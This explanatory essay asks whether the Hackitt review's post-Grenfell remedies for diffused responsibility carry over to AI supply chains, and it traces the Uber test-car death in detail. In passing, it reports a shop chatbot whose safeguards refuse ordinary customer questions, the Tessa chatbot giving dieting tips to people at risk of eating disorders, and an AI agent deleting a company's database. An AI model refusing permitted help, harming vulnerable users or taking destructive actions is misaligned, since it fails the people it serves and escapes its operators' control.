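# Preventing diffused responsibility when many parties build and operate one AI system: do the Hackitt review's remedies carry over?

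## What the Hackitt review found after the Grenfell Tower fire

Responsibility is diffused when several parties contribute to a risk and none treats controlling it as its own job. This has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence because an AI product is often the work of several organisations. One may train the underlying model, another build a product on it, a third host it and a fourth use it. When the product causes harm, each can say that safety was someone else's job. The building trade in England had the same problem earlier, and it ended in the Grenfell Tower fire. The fire led to legal remedies that may or may not work for AI too.

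A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. Two separate investigations followed. Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's workplace-safety regulator), reviewed the system of building regulation for the government. She published interim findings in December 2017 and her final report in May 2018. A public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, questioned the people who had worked on the tower and published its final report in September 2024. Hackitt designed her remedies six years before anyone had a full account of what went wrong at Grenfell, so the inquiry's findings are a useful test of them.

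### The tower and the firms that refurbished it

According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report*, the fire began in Flat 16 in the early hours and escaped into the outside wall. A refurbishment between 2012 and 2016 had covered the tower in insulation boards and, over them, a "rainscreen" of aluminium composite panels, which had two thin metal sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The Inquiry found in *The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower* (2024) that the choice of those panels was the main reason the fire spread so fast. The combustible insulation behind them contributed.

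The local council, Kensington and Chelsea, paid for the work, but the client was the Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which managed the council's housing with what the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) called a large measure of autonomy. The TMO's architect and lead designer was Studio E, which had no significant experience of cladding high-rise housing. One of its principals accepted that the firm would probably not have won the job in open competition. The fire engineer was Exova. In 2014 the TMO appointed Rydon as principal contractor on a "design and build" contract, under which the contractor is responsible for both design and construction. Studio E then went to work for Rydon, but Exova did not, and its role was unclear from then on. Another consultancy, Artelia, monitored Rydon for the TMO, and the council's building control department had to check the work against the Building Regulations.

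Rydon subcontracted the outside wall to a specialist, Harley. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recorded that Arconic made the panel material and sold it to a fabricator, CEP, which shaped it and sold it to Harley. A freelance designer produced Harley's construction drawings, and the firm that fitted the panels had no written contract. Celotex and Kingspan made the insulation, and nobody told building control that some Kingspan boards had replaced Celotex ones.

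### A fire strategy that nobody finished

Nearly all these parties handled the fire safety strategy that the TMO had hired Exova to write for the refurbished tower. A fire safety strategy explains how a building will meet the fire requirements of the regulations. One of those requirements, B4, is that the external walls must adequately resist the spread of fire. B4 mattered most for this project because the tower would be covered in new cladding.

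Exova issued a first version in October 2012, which did not mention the cladding. In its only sentence on B4, Exova stated that the changes would have "no adverse effect on the building in relation to external fire spread", with an analysis to follow in a future issue. Exova repeated the sentence in a second version in October 2013 and a third two weeks later, but never provided the analysis. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Terence Ashton, who led the work for Exova, had no basis for even a provisional opinion because he had not looked at any proposal for the wall.

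Ashton was waiting for Studio E to send him details of the cladding, while Bruce Sounes, the architect running the project at Studio E, expected Ashton to ask for whatever he needed. Sounes also took the sentence on B4 as a sign that Exova had no immediate concern about the wall, and Ashton did not realise that Sounes had read it that way. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week five*, Exova later argued that its brief covered only the conversion of the lower floors. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Exova promised in writing, three times, to analyse external fire spread.

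The third version then became part of the building contract between the TMO and Rydon, which gave it an authority its author had not intended. Philip Booth of Artelia had read it in November 2013, seen that more work was necessary and assumed that Rydon would see to it. Yet Artelia's minutes of a meeting in April 2014, which Booth checked, recorded the strategy as complete. Rydon said repeatedly at meetings that year that it would engage Exova, but never contacted it. When Simon Lawrence, Rydon's contracts manager, saw Exova's name in an email chain in September 2014, he wrote to Studio E that if it was getting "some free advice then great". By November the minutes no longer mentioned engaging Exova, and the TMO's project manager did not notice. Lawrence told the inquiry that Rydon did not normally hire fire consultants because building control was responsible for raising concerns of that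 kind.

Exova was still giving advice, although Ashton thought its appointment had ended. He went on answering questions as they arrived and did not tell the design team that he no longer considered himself part of it. On 18 September 2014 Neil Crawford, who had taken over at Studio E, sent Ashton the datasheet for the Celotex insulation, but Ashton did not open the attachment. The inquiry thought he would probably have warned the designers if he had read it and consulted Exova's materials specialists.

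Later that month Studio E sent the third version of the strategy to building control. John Hoban, the surveyor in charge, already knew of the sentence on B4 from the second version but did not ask for the missing analysis. Ashton's involvement in the project reassured him. It also reassured Crawford, who was confident about the insulation because he believed Exova knew a lot about similar buildings. An unfinished strategy may well have been more dangerous than none, since people could at least have seen that a consultant was missing.

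### What each party assumed about the cladding

The evidence on the panels was passed between firms in a similar way. In April 2014 Arconic gave Harley a product certificate from the British Board of Agrément, a body that assesses building products. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, Harley passed it on to Rydon and Studio E. The certificate's first page gave the fire rating specified in official guidance. A later section limited that rating to samples in particular colours and finishes, and showed that a fire-retardant version of the panel existed. Sounes did not read the whole certificate, and Crawford thought it unlikely that he had looked at it. Paul Hyett, the architect who advised the inquiry, concluded after some hesitation that a competent reader would have seen that the certificate did not cover the Grenfell panels and would have gone back to the manufacturer.

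Each firm had someone else in mind as the person who was checking. Yet each also had a duty of its own, as the findings of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry show when they are set side by side:

| Party | Duty it already had | Whom it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Studio E | By contract, to seek to ensure that all designs met the law | Harley, Exova, building control |
| Exova | By its appointment, to produce a fire strategy for the refurbished tower | Studio E, to send details of the wall |
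| Rydon | By contract, to answer for the whole design and for compliance with the Building Regulations | Studio E, Harley, building control |
| Harley | By contract with Rydon, to design and build the facade | Studio E, which it assumed had checked its own specification |
| Building control | By statute, to check compliance with the Building Regulations | The professionals on the project |

Studio E reviewed Harley's drawings only for what it called architectural intent, meaning whether they matched the original design. Harley assumed that the original design was sound, and neither firm asked whether the wall would burn.

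### Hackitt's diagnosis

Hackitt (2018), in *Building a Safer Future*, named four causes of failure across the whole industry before any of this detail was public. The first was ignorance: people did not read the regulations and guidance, or misread them. The same was true at Grenfell, where none of Rydon's employees on the project had any substantive knowledge of the Building Regulations, and Sounes had not read the guidance on B4.

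Her second cause was indifference, by which she meant a drive to build as quickly and cheaply as possible, and a habit of using loose wording in the rules to get round them. For example, Lawrence told the inquiry that some of the money saved by using cheaper cladding panels had probably become extra profit for Rydon, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap*. Ashton was irritated when a colleague added a paragraph to the strategy that pointed out a departure from the guidance on escape routes. He would have preferred building control not to notice it.

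Hackitt next found that it was unclear where responsibility lay, and that the fragmentation of the industry made this worse. Years later she told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, in *Building safety regulator* (2025), that people in the trade who talked to her in the weeks after the fire had known the system was broken. When she asked why they had not spoken up, some said that they had tried and others said, "It wasn't my job".

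The last cause was weak oversight and enforcement. Regulators did not check large or complicated projects more closely than others, seldom pursued offenders, and could impose only penalties too small to deter anyone. At Grenfell, Hoban had a very heavy caseload and approved the plans without any details of the insulation or the panels. His manager told the inquiry that there was little point in rejecting an incomplete application, because building work could continue anyway. In Hackitt's view, the four causes together had produced a "race to the bottom".

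### Three remedies and the Act that followed

Hackitt's proposals are based on a principle from workplace safety that those who create a risk should own and manage it. A review under Lord Robens in the early 1970s led to a new body of British health and safety law based on this principle. A decision in 1975 kept building safety out of the Health and Safety Executive's remit, so the principle protected the people who built a tower much better than the people who lived in it. Hackitt wanted to extend it to residents. Of her remedies, three matter for AI.

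A duty-holder is a person or organisation to whom the law gives a named safety duty. Hackitt modelled the role on the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, the site-safety rules that have given such duties to clients, designers and contractors since 1995.

A gateway is a point where work may not continue until a regulator is satisfied that the risks are understood and controlled. The builder must prove this, much as the operators of offshore platforms and large chemical plants must give their regulator a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular use.

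The golden thread is a building's digital safety record, which each duty-holder keeps up to date and passes on to the next, from design through occupation. Hackitt noticed its absence at once, because in the weeks after the fire nobody could tell her how many high-rise buildings England had, let alone how many had the same cladding as Grenfell Tower.

Hackitt warned the government not to treat these measures as a "shopping list", because they would work only as a package. Parliament enacted most of the framework in the Building Safety Act 2022, which is strictest for high-rise residential buildings. The Act put duties on those who commission, design and build them, and on "accountable persons" who look after them once people have moved in. It made the gateways and the digital record compulsory. It also created the Building Safety Regulator to oversee the regime, instead of the joint body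 of existing regulators that Hackitt had asked for. She told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that she was content with the new regulator, although its approvals were by then running late.

The regulator was originally part of the Health and Safety Executive. It moved to a new body under the housing ministry in January 2026, according to the UK government's *Annual Report February 2026* (2026). Ministers plan to bring it into a single regulator for the whole construction industry by 2028 or 2029.

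### How much clearer responsibility could have prevented

When Moore-Bick presented the final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, he said that all the deaths were avoidable. He said that many had failed the residents, including the government, the manufacturers and the London Fire Brigade, most through incompetence and some through dishonesty and greed. The dishonesty was mainly that of the makers of the panels and insulation, who the inquiry found had misled the market about how their products behaved in a fire. Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report implications for the Council* names the 72 dead and attributes their deaths to failings by the council and other organisations.

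Incompetence and lying are different faults from confusion about roles, and a clearer list of duties may not fix either. Lawyers for bereaved families, survivors and residents made this argument in a submission to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, blaming the disaster on incompetence, arrogance and wilful non-compliance. They said that many designers and contractors understood the guidance, and that manufacturers exploited those who did not. If they are right, the main lesson is about enforcement and training.

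The table above raises a further difficulty for Hackitt's diagnosis, because it shows that most of the duties existed. Studio E's contract, whose terms were based on the profession's standard form, required it to check whether Harley's designs were lawful, though the firm claimed it had no such obligation. Rydon had promised the TMO a building that complied with the regulations. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that these firms had misunderstood their obligations and in some cases had not paid attention to them.

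Early forms of all three remedies were in place at Grenfell. The site-safety rules that Hackitt used as her model applied to the refurbishment, and Rydon was the principal contractor under them. Exova generally thought that writing a fire strategy did not make it a "designer" with duties under those rules, but the inquiry held that it did. The law required an application to building control with full plans, which looks much like a gateway, but some work had begun before Studio E applied, and the drawings it sent still showed zinc panels after the project had moved to aluminium composite. Safety information also had to be handed over at the end, but the final "as-built" drawings left out the type of insulation and wrongly recorded that the cladding was partly zinc.

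Hackitt reasonably answers that the site-safety rules exist to control the risks of construction work, so a regulator who enforces them has little reason to ask how a finished wall will perform in a fire years later. A gateway can also stop a project, which the old plan approval could not do in practice. On that reading, Grenfell shows what happens when no one checks whether legal duties are met, which is why she wanted her recommendations adopted together.

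Clearer allocation of responsibility would still have done some good by itself. Rydon never drew up a matrix of responsibilities, an ordinary management tool that shows who is answerable for each part of a design. The inquiry blamed this omission for the cladding designers' failure to recognise that critical fire-safety decisions were theirs. The fire strategy is the clearest case. After Rydon's appointment, nobody accepted the job of finishing it, and the inquiry counted the failure to involve a fire engineer effectively from then on among the project's most serious flaws. Assigning the strategy to a named party would probably have prevented this.

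It is less certain that clear responsibility would have kept the panels off the tower. Ashton believed throughout that the rainscreen would be zinc. To reach the right answer, he would have needed accurate drawings and more knowledge of cladding, and he would have had to open the attachments he was sent. He would also have had to recognise that the manufacturers' literature was misleading, though the inquiry thought a careful reader could have done so. Clear responsibility seems to have been necessary at Grenfell, but with the same people and the same information it would probably often have failed.

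The inquiry's remedy was more specific than Hackitt's. It recommended a legal requirement that a registered fire engineer write a fire safety strategy for every higher-risk building, and that the applicant submit it before construction and again at completion. The UK government accepted this in full, but by February 2026 it was looking at ways to strengthen the rules without making the strategy compulsory, according to its annual report. Any such regulation was scheduled for 2029. Builders must already submit a fire and emergency file and a statement of how the building complies, but the law still does not require a fire safety strategy, the document that Exova left unfinished.

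## How responsibility is lost among the organisations behind one AI system

The main firms that refurbished Grenfell Tower knew one another and met regularly, yet none of them took responsibility for finishing the fire strategy. An AI product can have as many organisations behind it, and some of them may not know that the others exist.

### The parties and what each can see

The organisations that supply the data, model, software, computing and services behind one AI system are usually called the AI supply chain. "Chain" is slightly misleading because the network contains loops. For example, user data often goes back to the developer, which uses it to improve the model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model extracted the business relationships in them, producing a network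 of about 9,700 organisations. The study started from 36 model developers and did not have access to private deals, so its map is probably least complete for the small firms that build and run products.

Six kinds of party matter here. The developer trains the model, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. Data suppliers such as Scale AI collect or label its training data. Infrastructure suppliers include Nvidia, which designs chips, and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers. The integrator builds a product or service on a model that it may not have trained, and the operator puts the finished system to use. The affected person experiences what the system does but had no part in making it. One company can fill several of these roles, and the names vary. The EU AI Act calls the operator the "deployer", whereas *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues,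 2026) uses that word for the integrator and calls the operator the "user".

Suppose a tenant messages her landlord's repairs assistant to say that a wall socket smells of burning. The landlord bought the assistant from a small software firm. That firm's program adds its own instructions and the tenant's repair history, then sends everything to the AI model's developer through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. The model, running on a cloud company's servers, returns the word "routine". The program books an electrician for three weeks' time, and nobody at any of these companies has read the message.

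| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where the training material came from and how workers labelled it | The quality of the labels |
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, and some of its weaknesses | The model, its updates and the terms of access |
| Infrastructure supplier | How much computing its customer uses | Whether the service stays up |
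| Integrator (the software firm) | The instructions it wrote and the results of its own tests | The design of the assistant and the choice of model |
| Operator (the landlord) | Its buildings, its tenants and how soon an electrician can come | Whether to use the assistant, and whether staff check it |
| Affected person (the tenant) | That the socket smells of burning | Whether to telephone instead |

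The developer does not know that anyone is using its model to sort electrical faults, and the landlord does not know how the model handles short, calm messages about danger. According to Reed and colleagues, this is normal. Developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, while operators know how the models are used but not how they fail. Integrators, who adapt the model to the setting where harm would occur, are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

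Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of each party's view of the supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. In one of their examples, a vendor repackaged Amazon's facial recognition in exam-monitoring software and sold it to universities. A student whom the software failed to recognise would presumably complain to the university, which is two steps away from the company that trained the model.

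Cobbe and her co-authors also point out that the parties depend on each other unequally. An integrator may be unable to run its product without one developer, while that developer has many other customers and would lose little if the integrator left. Typically no party controls the whole system. The developer has the most power over how the system works but is far removed from where harm occurs.

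### The problem of many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the moral side of this problem in government. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson called this the problem of many hands. The usual answers were to blame whoever was at the top or to blame everyone collectively, and he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person had helped to cause the outcome and could have acted otherwise.

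Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, later applied these tests to large organisations and rejected some familiar excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, so nobody is responsible. Deliberate or negligent ignorance is also a poor excuse. An executive can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, a developer could not excuse itself by saying it had never heard of the landlord's repairs assistant, because it could have expected somebody to use a general-purpose model to sort urgent messages from routine ones.

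Thompson admits that even after his method has given everyone their proper share of blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm. He therefore proposes "prospective design responsibility", naming people in advance to watch over an organisation's structure and correct its defects. If they fail, everyone will know whom to blame. This is close to what Hackitt proposed for buildings. Thompson notes the irony that his remedy involves even more people.

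Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, brought the problem to computing and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were bugs, blaming the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it. Her later paper with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, discusses the difficulties that machine learning has added to these barriers.

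The largest change since 1996 may be in how companies sell software. In 1996, a vendor typically combined other people's components into one product and shipped it on a disk. Now, as Cobbe and colleagues explain, the supplier of a component usually keeps it on its own machines and runs it for the customer. A model's developer therefore continues to take part in the landlord's service every time a tenant sends a message.

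Thompson mainly asks whom to blame after a failure, whereas the problem in building safety and in AI is that nobody acted to prevent one. Organisations that expect blame to be spread across many parties have less reason to take care, so the first problem contributes to the second.

### Five ways a risk ends up with nobody

Companies often keep what they know about a risk to themselves. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason companies do not pass warnings down the chain to the operator. Sometimes there is no warning to pass on, because the company that created the risk has not noticed it. Operators and integrators can be secretive too. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which accountability fails, based on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. One interviewee, a professor of computer science,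 said that a company's use of AI "would almost be a trade secret", because it reveals the company's target market.

A proper risk assessment needs facts about how the model was made and where it will be used. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody has enough of both, which makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible". They are probably right about small firms that click "accept" on standard terms, but their conclusion seems too pessimistic for the biggest customers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that large enterprises can have considerable influence over their suppliers, and such a customer could presumably insist on seeing test results.

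Other faults belong to no single component. In an example from Hopkins and colleagues, a shop hires a vendor to supply a customer-service chatbot. The developer of the underlying model has built in safeguards that make it refuse certain topics, so the chatbot turns away people with reasonable questions about cleaning products, BB guns or sex toys, all of which the shop sells. The safeguards work as the developer intended, and the vendor's software may have no faults. More serious failures can arise in the same way, because each company tests its own part against its own idea of what might go wrong, and parts that pass their separate tests may still be unsafe in combination.

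AI agents make responsibility harder to trace. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and can call on other AI systems as it works. The full set of interacting parts may therefore not exist until the moment of use, so nobody could have tested it earlier. Nguyen and colleagues call this "recursive diffusion", since each new AI system adds another link to trace.

Programmers build large systems out of modules, which are self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing what is inside. This is usually good practice, but Widder and Nafus (2022) found in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* that it also affects what engineers feel responsible for. Their 27 interviewees worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but they saw dealing with that harm as someone else's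 job, almost always outside their own team.

Whom each speaker saw as responsible depended on where they worked. One engineer, whose tools had very general uses, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer goes on to make gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. Another had built a machine-translation demonstration from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying software, and he thought the client who deployed the translations should deal with any bias in them. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the end user. He was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers and hoped to stay out of those conversations altogether.

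Widder and Nafus also found cases where people acted on concerns about how their work was used. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported how the customer was using its software. An engineer whose team had been asked to track garment workers' movements saw from the footage that they worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and was glad when the team let the project slide until the client gave up. People acted in these cases because they had seen what the system was for, which becomes rarer as a business grows. The technical lead said that someone from his firm had met most of its customers in person, but that this "doesn't scale". The interviews took place before the boom in products built on chatbots. The sample was small and came partly through the researchers' contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how this attitude works than of how common it is.

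Contracts often pass the risk on to customers. Cobbe and colleagues report that companies offering AI as a service disclaim liability for the results of its use, while reserving the right to change or withdraw the service at will. Customers have little room to bargain because only a few firms can train the largest models and, as Hopkins and colleagues explain, switching to another may mean retraining staff and rebuilding much of a product. OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, comes with a standard open-source licence that also disclaims all liability.

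Transferring risk to one party need not diffuse responsibility, because a firm that answers for a whole design has good reason to check it. Rydon answered for the whole design at Grenfell but failed to check it. The usual AI terms, however, leave the risk with an integrator or operator that cannot examine the model and is therefore the party least able to reduce that risk.

A developer can also change its model after the integrator has finished testing. Unless the integrator can stay on a fixed version, its test results then no longer apply to the product in use. Hopkins and colleagues describe how an update may introduce new errors into a product without the operator knowing or being able to reverse the update. Anyone who opened up the wall at Grenfell could have spotted the substituted insulation, but a developer can replace a model without changing the product's name or screen. If something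 then goes wrong, the operator can blame the update and the developer can blame the way the integrator used the model, which Hopkins and colleagues call a "nobody's fault" environment.

These mechanisms reinforce one another. Nguyen and colleagues searched their material for statements that one condition led to another, and kept eight links that at least three passages supported. For example, splitting the work among organisations makes a bad outcome harder to trace, and each boundary gives someone a chance to pass on the blame. The researchers also turned their 20 conditions into a list of questions, applied it to OpenClaw using public documents, and found 17 of the conditions there.

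Nguyen and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that in some arrangements no amount of effort can achieve accountability. They mean only for as long as the arrangement lasts, and a law that gave a company a new duty would change it. The claim is therefore mainly an argument against relying on goodwill and better standards within the present arrangement. One of the conditions they describe could survive such a law. This is "nominal responsibility", in which a person is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. It came up in only six of the more than 500 passages they coded, so there is little evidence of how often it happens.

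### Why a worthwhile check may not happen

A company that knows about a risk and could remove it may still find that doing so does not pay. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing £10 million of harm, which is an expected cost of £200,000 a year. A yearly check that costs £60,000 and removes the risk would be worth making, because the expected net saving is £140,000 a year.

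Now suppose that five organisations build and operate the system and would share any loss equally. Each has an expected loss of £40,000 a year, so none will spend £60,000 on the check, and it isn't made. With three organisations, each share would be about £67,000, and one of them might pay for the check alone. With four, each share would be £50,000, which is less than the check costs, so none would have an incentive to pay for it alone. If the people who are harmed bear part of the loss themselves, each organisation's share is smaller still.

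The five companies could split the bill at £12,000 each and all would gain, but each would gain more if the other four paid. They would also have to find one another and agree on what to check, which is difficult when each knows only the companies one or two steps away in the chain.

Economists call this free riding. Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that it creates a role for an outsider, who can run incentives that do not "balance the budget", meaning that the rewards or penalties do not add up to what the team gained or lost. In the example, each of the five organisations would have to face the whole £10 million to have a full incentive. Together they would pay £50 million for £10 million of harm, and the extra £40 million would have to go to someone outside the group.

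Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that Holmstrom's result does not generally hold when team members dislike risk. This matters for AI systems because a loss of £10 million would bankrupt many small integrators.

Larger penalties also leave a coordination problem. If each organisation faces the full expected loss of £200,000, each would rather pay £60,000 than leave the risk in place, but would still prefer another organisation to pay. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied games of this kind, in which one volunteer is enough and everyone loses if nobody volunteers. He connected them with "diffusion of responsibility", which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used to explain why bystanders fail to help in an emergency.

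His model gives a figure for the example. Suppose that the parties cannot coordinate and that each makes the check with the same probability. Let *q* be the chance that any one party does nothing, and *n* the number of parties. In equilibrium each is indifferent between paying and waiting, so the cost of the check equals the loss multiplied by the chance that all the others do nothing:

£60,000 = £200,000 × *q*^(*n* − 1)

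With two parties, the chance *q* that each one skips the check is 30%, and the chance that neither makes it is 9%. With five parties, *q* rises to about 74%, and the chance that nobody makes the check is 22%. A single party facing the same loss would always make the check.

Experiments support this only in part. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018), participants playing a version of the game were less willing to act in larger groups when everyone faced the same costs. Groups with unequal costs largely overcame the problem, presumably because it was clearer who should act. *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* (2021) reports an experiment in which people who needed help got it sooner, and more often, in larger groups. Its explanation is that some bystanders are altruistic, and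 a larger group is more likely to include one.

AI supply chains are unequal, and a developer can usually test its own model far more cheaply than a landlord can. But if the developer's terms of service shield it from the loss, it also has the least reason to run those tests.

Having several parties check the same system can fail because each checks less carefully when it knows others are checking too. Suppose four reviewers each catch half of all faults, independently of one another. Together they miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Now suppose each relaxes because of the other three and catches only 15%. Together they miss 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 52%, which is slightly more than the 50% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

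The fall to 15% is an assumption, chosen to show how quickly the protection can disappear. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss faults independently, which is generous. If the integrator, the operator and an outside auditor all rely on the developer's test report, they will tend to miss the same faults, and even four careful reviewers will miss more than 6% of them. The surveyor and the architect at Grenfell made a similar mistake when each was reassured by the fire engineer's involvement.

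### How an AI product differs from a building

Construction has free riders and self-serving contracts too. The differences that matter for Hackitt's remedies are in how the two industries are organised.

| | High-rise building in England | AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a client for the whole? | Yes, as the TMO was at Grenfell | Usually only for the finished product, not for the model inside it |
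| Does the product stay fixed? | Mostly, between one set of works and the next | No, several parties can change it from a distance |
| How many uses share one component? | Many buildings may have the same panel | One model can serve a very large number of unrelated products |
| How visible are the parts? | An inspector can open up a wall | Most customers can only send inputs and look at outputs |
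| Can one regulator reach every party? | It can reach the site and those who work on it | Often not, as the parties may be in several countries |

The integrator is the closest equivalent to a building client. Cobbe and colleagues say that it "calls the supply chain into existence" when it builds an application. But it chooses from services that already exist, and a small software firm cannot ask a developer to train a model differently in the way a building client can ask for a different panel. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says that a single general-purpose model can have many uses, which makes it harder to say who should deal with the risks of each.

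People can see when a building is being refurbished on the scale of Grenfell Tower, because the work takes scaffolding, deliveries and an application to the council. An AI product's suppliers, though, may change from one request to the next. In an example from Cobbe and her co-authors, a program that detects a face in a video may then call on a separate recognition service that has its own suppliers. Integrators have more control if they download an openly available model and run their own copy, which they can leave unchanged for as long as they like.

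Sharing a component has advantages as well as dangers. After Grenfell, owners of buildings with similar cladding had to find it and remove it one building at a time. A developer that runs its model centrally can correct a fault for all its customers in a day, but it can also introduce one just as quickly.

Building records can be wrong, as Grenfell's were, but someone can still drill into the building to find out what is there. With an AI system, access alone would not solve the problem. An engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that in ordinary software it is clear when a specific line of code has caused a fault, but that AI systems are probabilistic and it is much harder to find out who is accountable.

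A regulator can go to a building site and stop the work, even if the materials came from abroad. AI companies have more freedom to choose where they operate. Cobbe and colleagues describe how these companies send data labelling to countries with weaker privacy and labour laws, and how cheap energy and lax planning rules can influence where the computing takes place. The European Union has written some of its laws to cover companies outside its borders, but enforcing them there is difficult. In the repairs example, a regulator in England might easily reach the landlord and the software firm, but the developer, the cloud company and the data labellers could be in three other countries.

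## Four AI incidents traced through the organisations involved

The landlord's repairs assistant is an invented example. Enough is publicly known about four real incidents to show who could have dealt with the danger and, in most cases, who knew about it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In 2023, a chatbot called Tessa gave dieting tips to people at risk of eating disorders, and later that year a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a software company's database.

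Four hand-picked cases can show how failures happen but not how often. Incidents become public when someone dies, a user complains loudly or a company publishes an account of what went wrong. Nobody writes up the occasions when a colleague's question prevented a failure, so these cases reveal little about how well ordinary arrangements usually work. Two of the cases involve self-driving cars, which record their own movements in far more detail than most AI products record what they do. The evidence is much better for the first case than for the last.

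### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had added its own experimental driving system to the car, and the system was driving it around a test route. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates accidents like this without assigning legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's own data and on video from inside the car. This makes the report the strongest evidence on any of the four incidents.

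The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

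The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second because false alarms might make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay was also meant to give the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

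The one-second pause mattered less than the earlier failure to predict her path and the absence of two other safeguards. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking at once within the limits Uber had set would have lowered the speed at impact only to about 35 mph, so the pause was probably not the fatal mistake.

One of these was Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo had enabled Uber to set the car up this way, and both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

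Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

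The other missing safeguard was a second employee. Until the autumn of 2017 Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then gave the note-taking to the driver, on a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars with the same staff.

On the night of the crash, Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time that the car was moving. The NTSB concluded from streaming records that she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She had instead told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such use.

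An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it cited consistent research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse at it as the system improves. Uber had some evidence of this from its own staff. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones and dismissed nine of them. Managers still rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's.

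### Safeguards that nobody added up

Uber had a reason for each of these decisions. Switching off Volvo's braking avoided interference, delaying the self-driving system's braking reduced false alarms, and removing the second employee put more cars on the road. Each decision also relied on the driver to catch any danger that might be missed as a result. Someone considering the decisions together might have noticed that they left one bored driver as the main protection for anyone who stepped into the road.

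Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was responsible for safety alongside other duties but had no background in safety management. This is perhaps the closest parallel to the Grenfell fire strategy, although here the gap was inside one company.

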